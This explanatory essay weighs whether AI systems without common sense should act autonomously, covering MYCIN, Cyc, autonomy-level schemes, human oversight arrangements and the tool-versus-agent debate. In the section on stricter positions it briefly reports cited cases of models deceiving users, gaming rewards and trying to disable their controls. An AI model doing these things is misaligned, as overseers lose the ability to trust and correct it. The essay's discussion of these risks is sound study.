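# Should AI systems that lack common sense be given high autonomy?

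## What autonomy, common sense and a human in the loop mean

Autonomy, in artificial intelligence (AI), is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding or approving them. People have long disagreed about how much autonomy to give a system that lacks common sense. An imaginary case on Penguin Random House's page for *Machines like Us*, a 2022 book by the computer scientists Ron Brachman and Hector Levesque, shows why. Someone sends a driverless car to the store to pick up a grocery order, and it stops at a traffic light that is stuck on red. The car can hold its lane, avoid obstacles and calculate a route, but these abilities don't help, and it waits there indefinitely. A human driver would soon guess that the light was broken and find a way round.

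Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, argue that nobody should deploy a supposedly autonomous system that lacks common sense. The opposing view is that many systems are worth having only if they act alone, and that the people meant to supervise them often do it badly. Both positions depend on a few terms that people use loosely.

### Common sense and commonsense knowledge

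Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching ordinary, practical goals. Commonsense knowledge is the stock of everyday facts that this ability draws on, such as that dead people stay dead and that you have to be near a thing to pick it up. You can answer a trivia question, such as whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow, with knowledge alone, but using common sense means letting such knowledge change what you do next or how you interpret a surprise.

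People do not use common sense all the time. Much of daily life is routine, and they brush their teeth or drive to work with hardly a thought. In Brachman and Levesque's account, common sense is what people turn to first when something unusual breaks the routine. They use it to quickly find a plausible explanation or a next step, and they turn to slower analysis if that fails.

The stuck light is an interruption of this kind. Kautz (2023), in a review also titled *Machines Like Us*, gives a fuller version of the story. The light has stayed red for five minutes, and the driver must work out why before it can change its plan. If the light is broken, it can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if a marching band is approaching and the date is July 4th, the city has probably closed the street for a parade, and the driver needs a route around the parade or a different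 store. To choose the right response, the driver needs to know about holidays and marching bands.

Kautz admires the book but doubts its method. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and the reasoning that Brachman and Levesque propose relies on typical cases and default rules, which provide no general way to pick the likeliest one. Without probabilities, Kautz argues, someone must write a rule to break every tie between competing explanations in every condition, and the number of rules becomes enormous. This criticism weakens the book's proposal for building common sense more than its definition of it.

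The term "common sense" also has a longer history outside computing. Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight meanings, including the combining of the five senses (from Aristotle) and the shared moral feeling of a community (from the philosopher Giambattista Vico). A car that got past a broken traffic light would show only practical common sense.

### Brittleness, expert systems and Cyc

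A system is brittle if it fails badly on cases just outside those it was built or trained for. The classic examples are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that held a specialist's knowledge, often as a collection of rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) critiqued one of the best known, MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked about the patient's symptoms and test results, matched the answers against the conditions in its rules, and recommended antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts on bacterial disease.

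McCarthy then supposes that the user tells MYCIN the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explains that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death.

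MYCIN failed more safely on cases that were further from its rules. It was finished before scientists understood the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, and when a user typed in a new bacterium, it replied "unrecognized response". A physician could hardly mistake that for advice, but the cholera recommendation looked like any other. Both cases fit McCarthy's definition of "brittle" programs, which are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

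MYCIN is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. McCarthy judged that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limits. A physician who read the cholera advice would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, but this safeguard worked only because the physician made the final decision. A member of the audience objected that saying programs need common sense was like saying that people who could fly would save the air fare, and asked how anyone could supply it. McCarthy answered that the need for common sense is not a truism, since MYCIN and chess programs do useful things without it.

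McCarthy had wanted to put common sense into the program itself since 1958, when he proposed the "Advice Taker". His test, which Bauer quotes, was that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. That requires a great many facts, and in 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started a project called Cyc to write them down. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness as one of the two main obstacles to building large intelligent programs. They observed that when people's specialist knowledge doesn't cover an unexpected situation, they fall back on more and more general knowledge, so a program needed general knowledge too. Lenat (1995) gives some of the entries: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is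 not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how such entries combine. If a program is told that a person sees their daughter take her first step, it can chain together rules such as "people love their children" and "a first step is an achievement" to conclude that the person is very probably smiling, and it can print every step of the argument.

Cyc grew to tens of millions of hand-written entries and took about 2,000 person-years. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that says the project cost $200 million and plainly failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is kinder and thinks that what Lenat attempted "still must be done". Brachman and Levesque attribute the trouble to the gap between having facts and using them. They call such a system a fancy calculator,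 because a person supplies the question and decides what to do with the answer, and the system has no goals of its own that the answer could serve. The car at the red light would have the same problem. It could easily store the fact that traffic lights sometimes break, but it would also need a way to retrieve that fact from among millions of others after five minutes and use it to change its route.

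### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and much of the current work on grading it concerns agents. An agent here means an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, spending money or sending messages. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the word has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the meaning. It is more useful to separate independence from the ability to act, because an agent can have many tools and still have to ask before using any of them.

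*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper grades autonomy by the role the user still has.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, or suggests an action and waits | Plans the work and starts or approves each action |
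| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work and takes over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes, without taking over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, approves or refuses, and sets conditions for approval |
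| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

To show that the levels do not depend on the model, Feng and colleagues give one agent, with the same tools at every level, a single request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. At level 4 the agent finds the literature and picks the datasets, and asks the user only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5 the user gets a finished report.

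Autonomy is therefore, in their words, "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while one that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised. This matters to the dispute about common sense because a developer who distrusts a system's judgement can still release it at a lower level of autonomy, and nobody has to raise that level when the model becomes more capable.

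Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability less cleanly when they turn to measurement. They propose letting an agent try a set of tasks alone, then adding help from the user one level at a time until the agent passes some threshold. The least help it needed determines its autonomy level. But how much help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, and may not match how much freedom the designer meant to allow.

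The engineering body SAE International has a separate scale for cars. At Level 4, the vehicle does all the driving within set limits, such as one part of a city, and must be able to stop safely without relying on a human to take over.

### In the loop, on the loop, or no human

Suppose that a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and an invoice for $4,000 comes in.

With a human in the loop, a human must decide or approve before the system acts. For example, an agent that pays invoices reads the invoice and fills in the transfer, then waits for a clerk to approve it before sending the money.

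With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. The agent sends the $4,000, and the clerk, watching a running list of payments, can cancel it if there is still time.

With no human in the loop, the agent makes payments without anyone watching. An accountant may find a mistake at the end of the month, after the money has gone. Red Hat's *Classifying human-AI agent interaction* calls this arrangement "behind the loop".

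In practice, the first two arrangements differ in whether the money is paid when the clerk does nothing. It is paid if the clerk is on the loop, but not if the clerk is in the loop. If the supplier's bank details changed yesterday and the email with the invoice urges quick payment, a sensible person would telephone the supplier. A clerk in the loop can apply that common sense before any harm is done, but a clerk on the loop has to do so quickly. If there is no clerk, the agent itself needs the common sense to check.

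These arrangements do not match the five levels exactly. An agent whose user is an approver has a human in the loop for consequential actions but may have none for the rest, so it could pay small bills without review and stop for approval on large ones. Much then depends on which actions count as consequential, and Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably tell as an open question. Their observer is a weak version of a human on the loop, who can shut the agent down but cannot correct a single payment. Their "user" may also be another AI system, so an agent that waits for a second program's approval is lower on their scale even though no human is in the loop.

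Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they will think before giving it. Feng and colleagues worry that users may lose interest and approve whatever comes up. Automation bias is a different problem. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A clerk shows this bias if they notice the new bank details on an invoice but approve it anyway because the agent has marked it as checked.

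Driverless vehicles add another arrangement, called remote assistance, in which a distant human gives the vehicle advice or information while it keeps driving itself. Someone at a desk could look at the stuck light through the car's cameras and confirm that it is broken. The car would still steer and brake itself, and would still have to judge when to turn round.

### Narrow and general-purpose systems

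A narrow system is one built or trained for one kind of task. MYCIN was narrow, and so were most of AI's successes in 2021, when Brachman and Levesque listed Go, facial recognition and the diagnosis of infectious disease among them. Today's general-purpose models fit the description less well, since one model can write a contract, fix a program and discuss a rash.

General-purpose models can be brittle too. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT answered first that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. That was an early model, and whether current ones have common sense has to be tested. But it has certainly become harder to say where a system's competence ends. A physician could read MYCIN's documentation and learn what the system left out. Nobody can list everything missing from a model trained on a large share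 of the text on the internet, so it is hard to tell which tasks fall just outside what it was trained for before something goes wrong.

Users now routinely give AI models small pieces of advice in plain English. This greatly weakens an objection Brachman made in an interview, TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, that you typically cannot give systems based on neural networks such advice, for example that a certain traffic light is quirky. The text today's models learned from also covers broken traffic lights, July 4th parades and invoice fraud, so they have far more information to draw on than MYCIN did. But having this information does not guarantee that a model will use it when an odd invoice arrives, just as having millions of facts did not give Cyc common sense.

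## The argument for withholding autonomy from systems that do not understand

Daniel Dennett argued for decades that skill often occurs without understanding, and that understanding is the rarer of the two. The case against letting AI systems without common sense act alone starts from this idea, which contradicts the usual assumption that someone who does a difficult job well must understand it.

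### Competence without comprehension

Dennett found the idea in both Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1868 a critic named MacKenzie summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that a maker can produce a flawless machine while knowing nothing about how to build one. MacKenzie meant this as ridicule, but Dennett accepts it as accurate in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*. Natural selection keeps the variations that happen to work. Over many generations this has produced eyes and wings, although nothing in the process knows what an eye is for.

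Animals often don't know why they do what they do. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't know that this is the reason it does so. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), an extract from an interview given around the time of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, compares a termite castle with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí planned the church in advance and directed the work, while no termite has a plan of the castle.

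Before there were electronic machines, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, often with a degree in mathematics. Turing saw that these people didn't need to know what arithmetic was. Each step depended only on the symbols in front of them and their state of mind at that moment, so a machine could follow the same steps without understanding them. Such a machine is faster and makes fewer slips, but if a misprint in a table made a bridge come out lighter than a bicycle, it would carry on calculating where a human computer might well have stopped to ask about it.

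Creatures without comprehension often act on their own. In the summary of a lecture for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett credits bacteria, oak trees and ants with "simple autonomy". They manage well in the surroundings that shaped them, but this sort of competence can fail. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) describes animals that learn to avoid a smell after a single bad experience that followed it, which he calls "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". A rat with this ability is easy to trick because it relies only on the smell, even though it seems to have drawn a sensible conclusion about its food.

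### Dennett's warning about "clueless machines"

The singularity is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over the world. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared it to an urban legend and said it distracted people from a nearer danger. He thought humanity had spent centuries learning enough about nature to control much of its own future, and was now about to hand that control to machines that can't think, "prematurely putting civilization on auto-pilot".

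People can come to rely on machines without ever deciding to, because each step makes sense by itself. A calculator does long sums faster than you can on paper and is almost never wrong. There is no point in memorising train timetables that your phone can look up, and a satellite navigation system keeps track of where you are better than you can. Doctors come to rely on diagnostic programs for the same reason. Dennett expected this to happen in every field, and imagined law and even science done by hand surviving alongside artisanal pottery and hand-knitted sweaters.

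In an earlier talk, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they* (2013), Dennett gives a small example of how software replaces people. He recalls an early speech-recognition program whose builders did not yet know how to make software guess the sounds in a recording, so they hired a phonologist to do that step by looking at charts of the sound. Later they wrote a program to do it and no longer needed the phonologist. Dennett thought that human stock traders were being replaced in the same way.

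The essay also explains why people misjudge what they are handing control to. Early researchers tried to separate artificial intelligence, which was engineering by any method that worked, from cognitive simulation, which tried to reproduce human thought, including its mistakes, but the public never kept the two apart. When a machine does something clever, people imagine a mind like their own inside it, though the recent successes had mostly come from no longer imitating human thought and instead searching huge amounts of data for patterns. According to Dennett, such a machine is powerful partly because it lacks the worries, memories and loyalties of a human mind.

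He saw nothing wrong with giving mental drudgery to machines on two conditions. The first is that people don't fool themselves about what the machines can do. This is hard, as people showed when they credited Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, with understanding it did not have. People who overrate a machine ask it to do more than its designers intended and then trust the answer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes a much earlier warning, from Ada Lovelace in 1842, against "exaggerated ideas" of the powers of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical calculator.

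Dennett's second condition is that people keep up their own skills, since otherwise they will be helpless if the machines stop. He thought that a crash of the internet could cause enough panic to destroy society in a few days. WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), a commentary on another interview with him, suggests that people who lost electricity would be worse off than their ancestors, who at least knew how to live without it. The commentary also points out that humans have depended on tools for as long as there have been humans. Dependence alone therefore can't be the objection, and it matters a good deal which skills people lose and whether they will need them again. (Medicine has some evidence on this.)

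The essay ends by calling the real danger "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The 2017 book puts more emphasis on the people who cede that authority. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes its last chapter, where the danger is that we will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools". Dennett's remedies there are mostly about honesty. He wanted people to ridicule needlessly humanlike voices and chat in software, and wanted the law to make advertisements list a system's known shortcomings, as drug companies must list side effects. Anyone who deliberately hid a system's gaps would go to jail. These measures are meant to help people see where a machine's competence stops, and would be pointless if he had wanted to keep the machines out of use altogether.

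### Stricter positions

Brachman and Levesque go further than Dennett. In a list of research topics, they write that "no system that purports to be autonomous should be deployed without common sense". They add that autonomous systems need to be responsible for their actions and open to advice. Their reason is that systems without common sense are brittle. When a driverless car reaches the limits of its expertise, it has nothing to fall back on, so it makes mistakes that look silly to any human. It also can't tell its passengers why it did what it did, and they can't correct it by explaining.

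Brachman and Levesque repeated the rule after large language models arrived. In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Brachman predicts that companies will release such systems anyway and that "we'll probably see the consequences". The article mentions a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in 2023, after another car threw the person into its path. Both men were cautiously excited about language models, but Levesque thought that the right principles have to guide what a system does and that reciting them is not enough.

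Two position papers from 2025 reject full autonomy on other grounds. One is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reviews agent products and research, and sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which functions to run and when to stop, but people wrote all the functions. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. The developers of a level-four agent can leave out any function that contacts strangers, but a level-five agent could write one.

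In the paper's account, risk grows with each level of autonomy because errors build on one another. A chatbot's false statement does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent may pick the wrong tool because of a false statement and then take five more steps based on that mistake. An agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop can also empty the account. People are also more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time, which makes the risk worse. The paper finds "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" but accepts semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control.

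The paper is less clear about where full autonomy begins. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. An ordinary coding agent in a sealed-off test environment is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but not the text. The text's definition is easier to defend, but it leaves room for a great deal of autonomy as long as someone has set limits that hold.

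*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale. A level 1 system achieves the objectives it is given, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as level 3 without responsible human oversight. Most of its twelve arguments concern bad objectives rather than missing common sense. It cites models that deceived their users, collected rewards through behaviour nobody intended, or tried to disable the controls on them. A system with excellent common sense could do all of this, perhaps more effectively. The paper therefore supports human oversight but adds little to the argument from lack of understanding. The exception is a section on blind trust, which reports studies of students who grew lazier in their judgement as they relied on AI.

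The four positions differ in what they prohibit and in what would end the prohibition.

| Position | What it opposes | Main reason | What would remove the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Authority far beyond a machine's competence | People overrate what machines understand | Evidence that the machine is competent at the task |
| Brachman and Levesque | Deploying any supposedly autonomous system that lacks common sense | Brittleness when the unexpected happens | Common sense |
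| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing agents that write and run code beyond set limits | Risk grows as people give up control | Nothing, since people should always keep some control |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Systems that set their own objectives without human oversight | Misaligned values, among other risks | Nothing, since some of the reasons have no time limit |

### The argument in five premises

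None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together from Dennett and from Brachman and Levesque, it runs as follows.

1. A system can be competent at a task without understanding it.
2. Competence of this kind covers only familiar kinds of situation, the kinds that the system's designers or its training prepared it for.
3. The open world produces other kinds.
4. In those, the system makes errors and does not notice them.
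5. A human overseer would notice, and would act in time.

Therefore such a system should not act without a human overseer.

The first premise, that competence without understanding is possible, is the hardest to dispute. Cuckoos and calculators are enough to establish it, but they don't show whether a particular AI system is another example.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. A calculator understands nothing, yet it can add two numbers that nobody has ever added before. Every sum is a familiar kind of problem, so a calculator used only for sums never faces one outside its competence. Premise 2 is more plausible for systems that learn from examples, because they may learn something other than what their makers wanted. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century but was responding to its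 trainer's involuntary body language. The horse answered correctly whenever the trainer gave the cue, so testing it with the same trainer would not have revealed this, however many sums it was given.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) reports similar problems with the neural networks of that time. It summarises a three-day workshop of thirty researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in 2018. Even the most successful networks could fail in unexpected ways on inputs only slightly different from their training data. AI systems quickly beat the human score on one popular reading comprehension test, but answering questions in general remained very hard for them. The test contained regularities that let a system choose the right answer by what one participant called "cheap tricks". This is a reason to be cautious about trusting a system because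 of its score. A high score shows that the system can do the tasks in the test, but gives little evidence of where its ability ends, and users will normally discover that limit only by exceeding it. Today's models train on far more varied material, so fewer situations are unfamiliar to them, though how many fewer needs to be tested.

Premise 3 explains why nobody minds that a chess program lacks common sense. Brachman and Levesque themselves say that this may not be a critical problem for a system that deals only with a board and pieces. Far more can happen on a street, and Levesque told TechTarget that you can't know everything that will happen and write it down in a manual, citing a parade and a crowded school pickup. The premise is clearly true of streets but less so of a warehouse laid out for robots, and a company can often reduce the problem by restricting where a system works.

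Premise 4 combines two claims, that the system makes errors and that it doesn't detect them, and the second makes the errors dangerous. Mitchell's workshop listed metacognition, the ability to model one's own thinking, among the things that go along with understanding, since it lets an animal or person know that they need more information and where to look for it. A system that could reliably detect when a situation was beyond its competence could stop and ask for help, even if it understood nothing else about the situation. MYCIN came close to this when it rejected an unknown bacterium, but in the cholera case it had no such signal, because it recognised every item the physician typed in.

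In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated driving system had some of the right information but used it poorly. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes the crash, drawing on the US safety investigators' preliminary report. An Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road six seconds before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that the car had to brake hard only about one second before impact, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking because false alarms might have made the car drive erratically. A person who could not make out what was in the road ahead would have slowed down to find out. The car was not designed to treat the changing labels as a warning, though they could have served as one.

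The same crash counts against premise 5, because a safety driver was in the car. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case that supports the premise. In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing the different warning systems. They had a few minutes, several independent sources and a very strong reason to doubt what they saw, and many overseers have none of these. How well people do in more ordinary conditions has to be tested by experiment, and the conclusion depends on the result. If premises 1 to 4 are true but premise 5 is false, adding an overseer achieves little, and the first four premises would then support either keeping the system out of open settings altogether or accepting its errors.

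### Proven competence or common sense?

Dennett could agree with Brachman and Levesque on the first four premises and still disagree with them about what to allow. He objects to giving a machine authority beyond its competence, so his principle lets a machine act alone on tasks where it has shown competence. It permits an automatic lift, for example, which has no common sense but decides when to stop and open its doors, and carries people safely without an attendant. Brachman and Levesque's rule, read literally, forbids such a lift, though their remark about chess suggests they would make an exception for any system that operates in such a limited world.

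MYCIN is a harder case. Given its good scores, a hospital that followed Dennett might have let it prescribe within its own field without a physician's signature. Brachman and Levesque would have refused, because they worry that nobody tells the program whether a case falls within that field. A patient with meningitis may also be pregnant, or have an illness the program does not cover, and someone has to recognise that the case is no longer the kind on which the program was tested. Engineers can keep a lift within its tested conditions in advance, with walls, doors and a weight limit, but in a hospital someone has to check each patient.

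The disagreement is largely about whether people can mark the limits of a system's competence from outside. If they can, Dennett's principle is better, because it doesn't reject useful machines for lacking an ability they will never need. If they can't, his principle becomes something close to Brachman and Levesque's rule, since "proven competence" then means competence in cases that resemble the tests, and identifying those cases takes common sense. The limits are harder to mark for general-purpose models. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, recommended building things "rather like oracles" instead of humanlike agents, so that machines would answer questions and people would decide what to do.

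### Objections and replies

Dennett's essay seems to contain an objection to its own conclusion. He wrote that if Watson, IBM's question-answering system, proved better than human experts at diagnosing patients from the available data, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, whether or not it could think. A doctor who defied it would invite a malpractice suit. But if a machine that doesn't understand medicine should prevail over a doctor who does, it is hard to see what is wrong with giving authority to clueless machines.

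The two statements are consistent, because the obligation covers only the task at which the machine is better. Someone still has to ask whether the available data are the right ones and whether anyone has tested the machine on this kind of case. The doctor with the cholera patient would be obliged to take MYCIN's advice about the antibiotic seriously, and also to replace the lost fluid. In practice, however, this division of labour is unstable. A doctor who expects a lawsuit for overruling the machine will rarely do so, even in the strange cases where it would be right, and may therefore lose the skill to know when to. This is the gradual handover that Dennett warned about, and his essay offers little to stop it beyond telling people not to fool themselves. Watson is less of a problem for Brachman and Levesque, since their rule concerns systems that act by themselves and doesn't stop a doctor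 from consulting one. The rule has a drawback only where the better machine has to act alone or not at all.

Another difficulty is that comprehension may come in degrees, as Dennett himself thought. He argued that as a machine's competence "grows and grows", the claim that it has no comprehension at all becomes less convincing. Living cells are made of parts that are not alive, and he saw no reason why comprehension could not also be built from parts that lack it. In a talk for Big Think, he called it an effect of many competences rather than their source. If so, "systems that do not understand" is not a well-defined group, and a rule about them has no obvious cut-off. Melanie Mitchell reports that participants in her workshop shared the intuition that AI lacked humanlike understanding but could not define "understanding", and instead listed things that accompany it.

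The argument can survive this objection if it drops the word "understand". Premise 4 needs a set of abilities that people can test, such as noticing that a situation is odd, looking for the missing information, and changing the plan. A system may have more or less of each. Brachman and Levesque already define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively, so their definition doesn't require inner understanding. But their rule needs a threshold for how much common sense is enough, and they give none. For example, their rule doesn't settle whether to release a system that copes with nine surprises out of ten. Dennett's principle adapts more easily because authority can grow with competence.

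A critic may also say that only reliability matters. A passenger wants the car that crashes least, whether or not it understands anything. Wheeler takes this objection seriously. Robot surgeons will quite likely make more accurate movements than human surgeons on average, and if they do, that is evidence for giving them control. Suppose, though, that 1,000 of 100,000 cases are unfamiliar. A machine makes errors in 0.1% of the familiar cases and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, while a human makes errors in 0.5% and 5%. The machine would make fewer errors overall (399 against 545) but more in the unfamiliar cases (300 against 50).

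| | Machine alone | Human alone | Machine, with a human taking the unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 99,000 familiar cases | 99 | 495 | 99 |
| Errors in 1,000 unfamiliar cases | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 399 | 545 | 149 |

The machine handles unfamiliar cases badly but still makes fewer errors overall, so brittleness alone is not a sufficient reason to prefer a human. But that result depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. With 2,000 of them instead of 1,000, the machine makes 698 errors and the human 590. A record gathered in one city or hospital may not show how common unfamiliar cases will be in the next. The arrangement in the last column produces by far the fewest errors, but it is possible only if a person or a system can tell the unfamiliar cases from the rest. Counting errors also ignores their severity, and a mistaken missile warning is far more serious than a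 mistaken invoice.

Wheeler adds that a network may make errors where no human would look for them. Researchers took pictures of cars that a network recognised and changed them too slightly for people to notice, and the network then classified them as "not cars". Designers can add such pictures to the training set, but Wheeler suspects that the problem will reappear elsewhere. He concludes that a system needs to sort the world reliably into the categories that matter to us, such as soldiers and civilians, before anyone gives it even mild autonomy. This is also a demand for reliability, but a more specific one than a low average error rate. The reliability objection therefore succeeds against anyone who requires understanding for its own sake, but is much weaker against someone who thinks understanding keeps a system reliable when conditions change.

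Finally, people also act without understanding. Dennett says that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species". Adults use words for years without being able to explain them, and thinkers reject theories on instinct. People who work in large institutions are often badly mistaken about what the institution is doing. Brachman and Levesque describe most of a normal day as mindless routine. If acting alone required understanding, few people could be allowed to do it for long.

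Both replies to this rely on what people can do when the routine breaks. Dennett says that even the most deluded human can "wonder what it's all about", which no termite can. For Brachman and Levesque, the driver who has been on autopilot since leaving home starts to think when the light stays red. The relevant difference is that people have this ability in reserve, and a system could meet that standard without thinking hard all the time. But people don't always meet even this modest standard. Brachman conceded to TechTarget that common sense "only takes you so far", and the article notes that subway stations still need signs telling people not to climb down onto a live track for something they have dropped. An overseer who has watched a machine work perfectly for six hours can wonder whether something is wrong, but may not do so when it is.

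## The argument that useful systems need autonomy

The case for autonomy usually starts with the limits of human oversight. A person can check a system's decisions only if they are close enough to see what is happening, quick enough to respond, and free to pay attention. A Mars rover's drivers are too far away, the pilot of a diving fighter jet may be too slow or unconscious, and a company that runs thousands of agents may have too few people to watch them. In such cases, requiring human approval for every action makes the system far less useful or stops it from working at all, whether or not it has common sense.

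### Tool AI and agent AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed that even very advanced AI should only advise. He was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and was criticising an institute that worried about powerful AI agents. He modelled his proposal on Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

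Karnofsky described such a program as having two steps. The first calculates which action would score best. In a "tool", the second step summarises the result for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. In an "agent", the second step carries out the action. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all software, so he thought they could nearly always build the tool. He also thought people could stop reviewing a particular step once it was clear that it worked as intended.

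The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last, because agents are both more profitable and more intelligent. The first claim relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If software takes one minute to reach a decision and a person takes another to approve it, even instantaneous software would only double the speed of the process. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so a firm gains more by removing them. Branwen also reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that the workload was gradually leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny.

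Chess shows how a human overseer can become a handicap. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the human picked among them. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Branwen suspects that something similar is true of airline pilots, since human error causes most accidents. That evidence is weaker because accident statistics leave out the flights that pilots saved, while the result of a chess game reflects the human's good moves as well as the bad ones.

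Removing people also has risks. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen isn't surprised, because a high-speed trading firm can't have many humans in its loops, and they may not find the fault before the losses mount. The example supports an automatic limit on losses at least as well as it supports more autonomy.

Branwen also claims that acting makes a system more intelligent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, when it could explore positions that no human game contained. On this view, brittleness is a reason to give a system autonomy. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of how to recover from one, and a system trained only on those records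 may behave bizarrely outside routine use. A system that acts will encounter such situations and can learn from them. But AlphaGo's losses in practice games did no harm, so its success is a good reason to let a system act in a game or simulator during training, but a much weaker reason to let the finished system act in the world without approval.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the plan may well involve using the tool itself as an agent, because the tool is the most effective resource its owner has.

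Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He called this short-sighted greed and thought security measures should be used to stop them. Branwen could agree with that judgement and still be right about what people will do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning about advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Branwen's reading list includes an opposing view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically. The forecast about agents has done well so far, but that doesn't settle whether people should welcome agents, since competition can push a firm to drop a useful check as easily as a useless one.

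### Robots without a model of the world

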